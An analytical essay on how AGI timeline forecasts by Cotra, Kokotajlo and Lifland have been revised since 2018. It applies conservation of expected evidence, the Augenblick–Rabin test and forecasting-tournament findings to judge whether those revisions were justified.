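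A run of revisions in one direction is weak evidence of bias, because a forecast's median moves later as time passes without an arrival. A reader can estimate how much of a delay comes from waiting alone. If the forecaster gave probability *q* to a period that has since passed without an arrival, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a cumulative probability of (1 + *q*) ÷ 2. Cotra's forecast of August 2022 gave 10% by about 2026, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. If nothing arrived in the four years to 2026, her median would move five years later to the 55% point, which is about 2045 on a straight line between her last two figures.

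The passage of time without AGI explains much less of the shift to later forecasts in 2025. Suppose that in April 2025 Kokotajlo had given AGI a generous 5% chance of arriving by January 2026, and that his cumulative probability rose by 10 percentage points a year around his median. When AGI didn't arrive by January, his median would move to the date by which he had originally given AGI a 52.5% chance of arriving, which is three months later. His median actually moved by about two and a half years, so nearly all of the shift came from a change in what he believed.

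The rule also applies to his remark in December 2025 that he expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates. The remark alone doesn't break the rule, because a forecaster can think a revision towards earlier dates is more likely as long as the less likely revision towards later dates would be larger. But he also wrote, in the AI Futures Project's announcement of its new model, that private information pushed him towards earlier dates "in expectation", which is the average that the rule constrains. He weighed this against a wish to err on the side of caution, and kept his median. If his caution came from a belief about how often such models give dates that are too early, he had no reason to expect a shift in either direction on average. If it was a margin that he planned to drop once the information became clearer, his December median was later than his own beliefs implied.

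### A test that compares movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule into a test that works without knowing what the evidence was. They measure the movement of a belief as the sum of the squared changes in its probability. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and is zero when the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement between any two dates equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps making large changes without becoming surer is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes very sure with hardly any movement is probably ignoring relevant evidence.

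A simple example is a bet that two coin tosses will both come up heads. The belief that the bet will win starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

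Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022. The movement, which is the square of the change, is 0.2², or 0.04. Her initial uncertainty was 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, which is also the total movement she should have expected by the time the question is settled, in 2036 at the latest. The revision was a little under a third of that total, so its size does not look excessive.

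Her uncertainty rose by 0.10 to 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275, because 35% is closer to an even chance than 15% is. Movement over those two years was 0.04, so it exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. This excess does not by itself show that she overreacted, because a single revision shows only one of the outcomes that were possible beforehand. Suppose that in 2020 she had a one-in-three chance of learning something that would take her to 35%, and a two-in-three chance of learning something that would take her to 5%. These average to 15%, so her 2020 forecast is consistent. In the second case, movement would be 0.01 and uncertainty would fall by 0.08, a difference of −0.07. The average difference, weighted by the chance of each case, is (0.14 − 2 × 0.07) ÷ 3, which is zero.

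The rule also implies that a belief of 15% has at most a 43% chance (0.15 ÷ 0.35) of ever reaching 35%. If it got there more often, its average would exceed 15%, because it can't fall below zero to compensate. A rational forecaster might therefore easily have made a revision like Cotra's.

Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a series of forecasts would have to move before anyone could call it irrational with 95% confidence. Their simplest bound divides the initial uncertainty by 0.05, which gives 2.55 for a forecast that starts at 15%. A sharper bound gives about 1.95, which Cotra would have needed almost fifty 20-point revisions to reach. No matching bound exists for too little movement, because a rational belief can approach certainty in tiny steps. Cotra worried that an unconscious incentive made her update sluggishly, but this test cannot detect that in one person's forecasts.

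Pooling many series makes the test stronger. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, or initial uncertainties that add up to 3, which would take about 24 forecasts like Cotra's. The forecasts would also have to be independent, but most people who publish AI timelines read the same benchmark results and one another's work, so 24 of their forecasts would provide far fewer than 24 independent tests.

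Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty also can't show whether a single revision from a published median was justified. A median is the date by which the forecaster's probability reaches 50%, and when a probability moves from 50% in one step, the movement always equals the fall in uncertainty, whatever the new figure is. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an AC was late 2029, so his probability of one by April 2030 was a little over 50%. By August it was 90%. The movement is about 0.4², or 0.16, and the uncertainty fell from about 0.25 to 0.09, which is also 0.16. The two would have matched just as well if he had moved to 90% for no reason.

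Revised dates are even harder to judge than revised probabilities. A probability lies between 0 and 1, which gives its changes a natural scale. A date has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, is very likely under some process. The same problem affects medians. A forecaster who goes from 2027 to 2031 and back to 2028 may be changing the date without good reason, or may have seen evidence that justified every change. To tell which, a reader needs to know how wide the forecaster's distribution was each time, so a full distribution is more useful than a date.

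A forecaster can also pass the test with a wrong model of the world, as long as they update correctly given their beliefs about how evidence arises. Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress was the largest source of error in her 2020 forecast, but it would not show up in how her probabilities moved.

### The authors' medians since 2018

The longest public records of revision belong to Kokotajlo and Lifland. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project collected their median dates for AGI from old posts, surveys and forecasting sites. The last row adds the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April:

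| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (reconstructed) | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (reconstructed) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 ("point of no return") | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (approximate) |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
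| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The entries at the top of the table are less reliable than those at the bottom. Kokotajlo gave no median in 2018. On the forecasting site Metaculus, he put a 30% chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which Lifland later wrote "maybe means something like 2070". In early 2020 Kokotajlo raised the chance to 40%, which became a median of 2050. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival would instead give medians of about 2061 and 2047. The apparent 20-year shift therefore comes from a change of ten percentage points, and its size depends on the assumed shape of the rest of the probability curve.

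Kokotajlo's forecast next fell by 20 years, to 2030, but the milestone had changed to a point of no return, which could come before AGI. Another entry used for the table, from November 2023, was for the date when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. In 2021, Lifland described his views as roughly those of Holden Karnofsky, so his 2060 date comes from Karnofsky's published figures of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

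Even with these cautions, the runs of revisions in the same direction are striking. Every change in Kokotajlo's median before 2025 was to an earlier date, and so was every change in Lifland's until July 2025. Both medians then moved later until about the end of 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's first run contains five moves, of 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years. If earlier and later moves had been equally likely every time, the chance of five earlier moves in a row would have been 1 in 32.

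When a forecaster's distribution has a long tail of late dates, strong evidence that AI is close can move the median earlier by decades, while each uneventful year moves it later by only a little. A consistent forecaster with such a distribution should therefore expect many small delays and a few large jumps to earlier dates. The records partly fit this pattern, since the jumps of 2020 to 2024 were much larger than the delays of 2025. But most of those delays came from rebuilding and correcting a model, and hardly any came from uneventful years passing.

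Lifland's explanations are better evidence than the count. In 2021 he leaned towards later dates because he thought that people who expect AI soon are more likely to take an interest in it. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd of forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he put the chance by 2036 at about 20%. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved to 2038 by January 2024, but he suspects the reasons were faster progress, such as GPT-4, and "perhaps further digesting Ajeya's update". Ajeya Cotra had published that update 17 months earlier. If Lifland was still absorbing it, he reacted too little when it appeared, and some of his run of revisions was predictable.

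Kokotajlo's record supports that charge less. The medians he gave in November 2020 and January 2026 are about half a year apart, although they are for different milestones. In between, he moved his median three years earlier and then back, so a reader who ignored every revision in those five years would have ended up with nearly the same forecast.

These forecasters' revisions aren't independent of one another. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 in February 2025 came mainly from an argument that Lifland was developing, Lifland was still absorbing Cotra's work in 2024, and Cotra credited Kokotajlo with some of the thinking behind her revision. When they revise in the same direction, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters normally is.

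### What forecasting tournaments show about revision

It will be years before most people can score AI timelines, so the best evidence on good revising comes from questions that resolve quickly. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed four seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. It covered 481 questions, half of them open for less than 81 days, and 515 people who worked alone and had each revised a forecast on at least ten questions. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for each possible answer. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

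To avoid finding patterns that were only luck, they split each person's questions into two random halves, measured revising habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. An average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed a probability by 20 points at a time. People who revised more often, and by less, did better:

| Revising habit | Brier score on other questions |
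|---|---|
| Small and frequent changes | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent changes | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent changes | 0.432 |

People who re-entered their old number did slightly worse than others, after allowing for other habits. The superforecasters, the top 2% of each season, later made about five forecasts per question in steps of 11 points.

Shrinking every revision does not generally make forecasts more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each change up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved them by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger changes and 25% from smaller ones. Forecasters who made small changes were accurate because they started close to the right answer and had less to correct. Frequent revisers were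 no better than others at the start, but improved as they followed the news.

Augenblick and Rabin used data from the same tournament, covering almost 300 events and over 3,000 forecasters, and found about 20% more movement than a rational forecaster would show. This result suggests too much revision and the previous one too little, but they are compatible if people's forecasts swing back and forth too much along the way and still finish too close to where they began. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests how that could happen. In a controlled experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence.

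A single new model or impressive demonstration is usually weak evidence, and a large change in a forecast after one deserves suspicion. When a forecaster discovers that a central input had been wrong for years, the evidence is strong, and a shift of a few months may be too small. By this standard, Cotra's 2022 revision changed too little on the most important point, because she did not change her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

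It is doubtful how far the tournament findings apply to AI timeline models. The forecasters got scores within months, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where information comes in rare, decisive pieces, as in clinical drug trials. METR's report on Anthropic was such a piece. The forecasters also didn't have to build a model of how the world works and then find out that part of it was missing. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts about once a quarter in 2026, which resembles the better forecasters' habit of updating often, but the updates often moved the forecasts by more than a year. The tournament supports frequent publication more clearly than any view on how large the updates should be.

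### Advice on using the forecasts

People close to these models have given four pieces of advice about them, and the record of revisions is long enough to test each one.

In his Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report, Scott Alexander advises readers to treat forecasts "lightly, as small updates" that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. He also criticizes taking a forecast's flaws as a reason to believe that nothing unusual will happen. A forecast that may be wrong could be too late as easily as too early.

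The record supports him on the second point. Cotra's 2020 model now looks about 20 years too late, the April 2025 model had errors that made it two years or more too early, and its successor's dates moved earlier three times within a year. The advice about small updates is harder to follow than it sounds. Suppose a reader in 2020 would have given a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2036 without any model, and let Cotra's figures count for one fifth of their opinion. Her 15% would have raised the reader to 7%, and her 35% two years later to 11%. The reader avoids the jumps in her forecast but still gives a far lower probability than almost everyone in the debate now does. Small updates protect a reader from a bad model, but they also preserve a bad starting point, such as a belief, based on no model, that nothing much will happen.

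Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast. This is a reason to widen a published distribution before using it, particularly at the early end, because a model that leaves out a source of faster progress gives early dates too little probability.

The physicist titotal doesn't object to rough models as an exercise, but does object to people treating them as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them. titotal wants a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good match to past data, and recommends choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong. One reader asked in reply which less shoddy model to base decisions on instead. Everyone who chooses a career or a pension assumes some AI timeline, even if they have never thought about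 it.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the decision. Suppose one person will retrain if there is at least a 20% chance of AGI by mid-2035. Every median that Lifland has published since April 2025 puts that chance at 50% or more, so his revisions would not have changed this person's plan. Another person, who will retrain only if AGI is more likely than not before 2032, would have said yes in April 2025, no in July, and quite possibly yes again after November 2026. titotal's warning is right for the second person, who should probably look for a choice that can wait, but it has less force for the first.

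In February 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need some money within the next three years, since that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. By January 2026, his median had moved almost four years past that date. Someone who had spent everything based on the first forecast would have been in trouble if the second was right.

Lifland advises adding time for errors that nobody has found yet, and he does so in his own forecasts. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the date from either version of the model. Corrections then moved those two dates to November 2029 and March 2030, so his allowance closely matched the effect of the errors that were found. Conservation of expected evidence requires some such allowance, because a forecaster who expects corrections to push the date later should already forecast the later date.

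He made the same kind of adjustment in December 2025, when he moved his AC median from the new model's late 2030 to mid-2032, citing unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data, and moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Eight months later his median was January 2030, earlier than the model output he had distrusted. This doesn't prove that he was wrong to adjust it, since no AC has arrived, but it does show that hidden errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. The same adjustment would have added years to the forecast in Cotra's 2020 report, which was already far too late.

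Which way to adjust a forecast depends on what the model leaves out. The April 2025 model omitted things that slow research down, such as the need for computing power to run experiments, while Cotra's omitted things that speed it up, such as AI doing some of the research. When Lifland forecast the time from an AC to superintelligence, he thought unknown errors were a reason to expect a slower transition there too. But he considered the omission of automated chip production more important, and raised his chance of a transition shorter than three years from 43% to 60%. A reader who wants to adjust a forecast should list the model's omissions before deciding whether to lengthen or shorten it.

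Cotra trusted her broad conclusion, that radical change might come soon enough to matter for ordinary plans, more than her numbers. No revision since 2020 has weakened that conclusion, including those that moved dates later. It has held up partly because it is vague. It is true of a forecast of 2030 and of one of 2045, and almost nothing that could have happened in the past six years would have refuted it. A funder can use it to decide whether to take the subject seriously, which is what Cotra's employer had asked, but not to judge whether a five-year project will finish in time.

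### Checking a revision

When an author announces a new date, a reader can find out what changed by asking five questions. The answers for the revision of April 2026, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for an AC about a year and a half earlier, show how it works:

| Question | April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do both dates refer to the same milestone? | Yes, an AC |
| Are both dates the same statistic? | Yes, medians |
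| Do they come from a model or a person? | From two people's overall forecasts |
| What kind of revision is it? | New evidence on time horizons, with changes of judgement by both |
| How far has remodelling moved the answer before? | 15 to 18 months in May 2025, and about two and a half years more by December |

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, readers can't subtract one date from the other and should look for a pair they can compare. The third question separates a model's output from its author's belief. The answer to the fourth determines how readers should respond. If the revision corrects an error, they should discard the old figure. If it reflects new evidence, they should ask whether they have already seen that evidence. They should give a change of judgement about as much weight as their trust in the person warrants, and a redefinition gives them no reason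 to change their minds.

If rebuilding the model recently moved the date by two and a half years, the choice of structure alone leaves at least that much uncertainty, and a shift of a year and a half is within it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's new medians were therefore compatible with their old ones, given what they knew about their model's weaknesses. A reader could reasonably accept the direction of the change but consider the new dates just as uncertain as the old ones.

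The two main pieces of evidence behind the April revision were also public before the authors announced it. METR had released its new task suite in January, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. Anyone who had already adjusted their forecast for those results would count them twice by adjusting again in April. The announcement added the authors' interpretation, chiefly a shorter doubling time and Kokotajlo's view that an AC needs a time horizon of one year, not three. Assuming steady doublings, the shorter horizon alone accounts for about six months of his shift. For a reader who had followed METR's results and has no reason to share his judgement about the horizon, the revision justifies a move of a few months at most.
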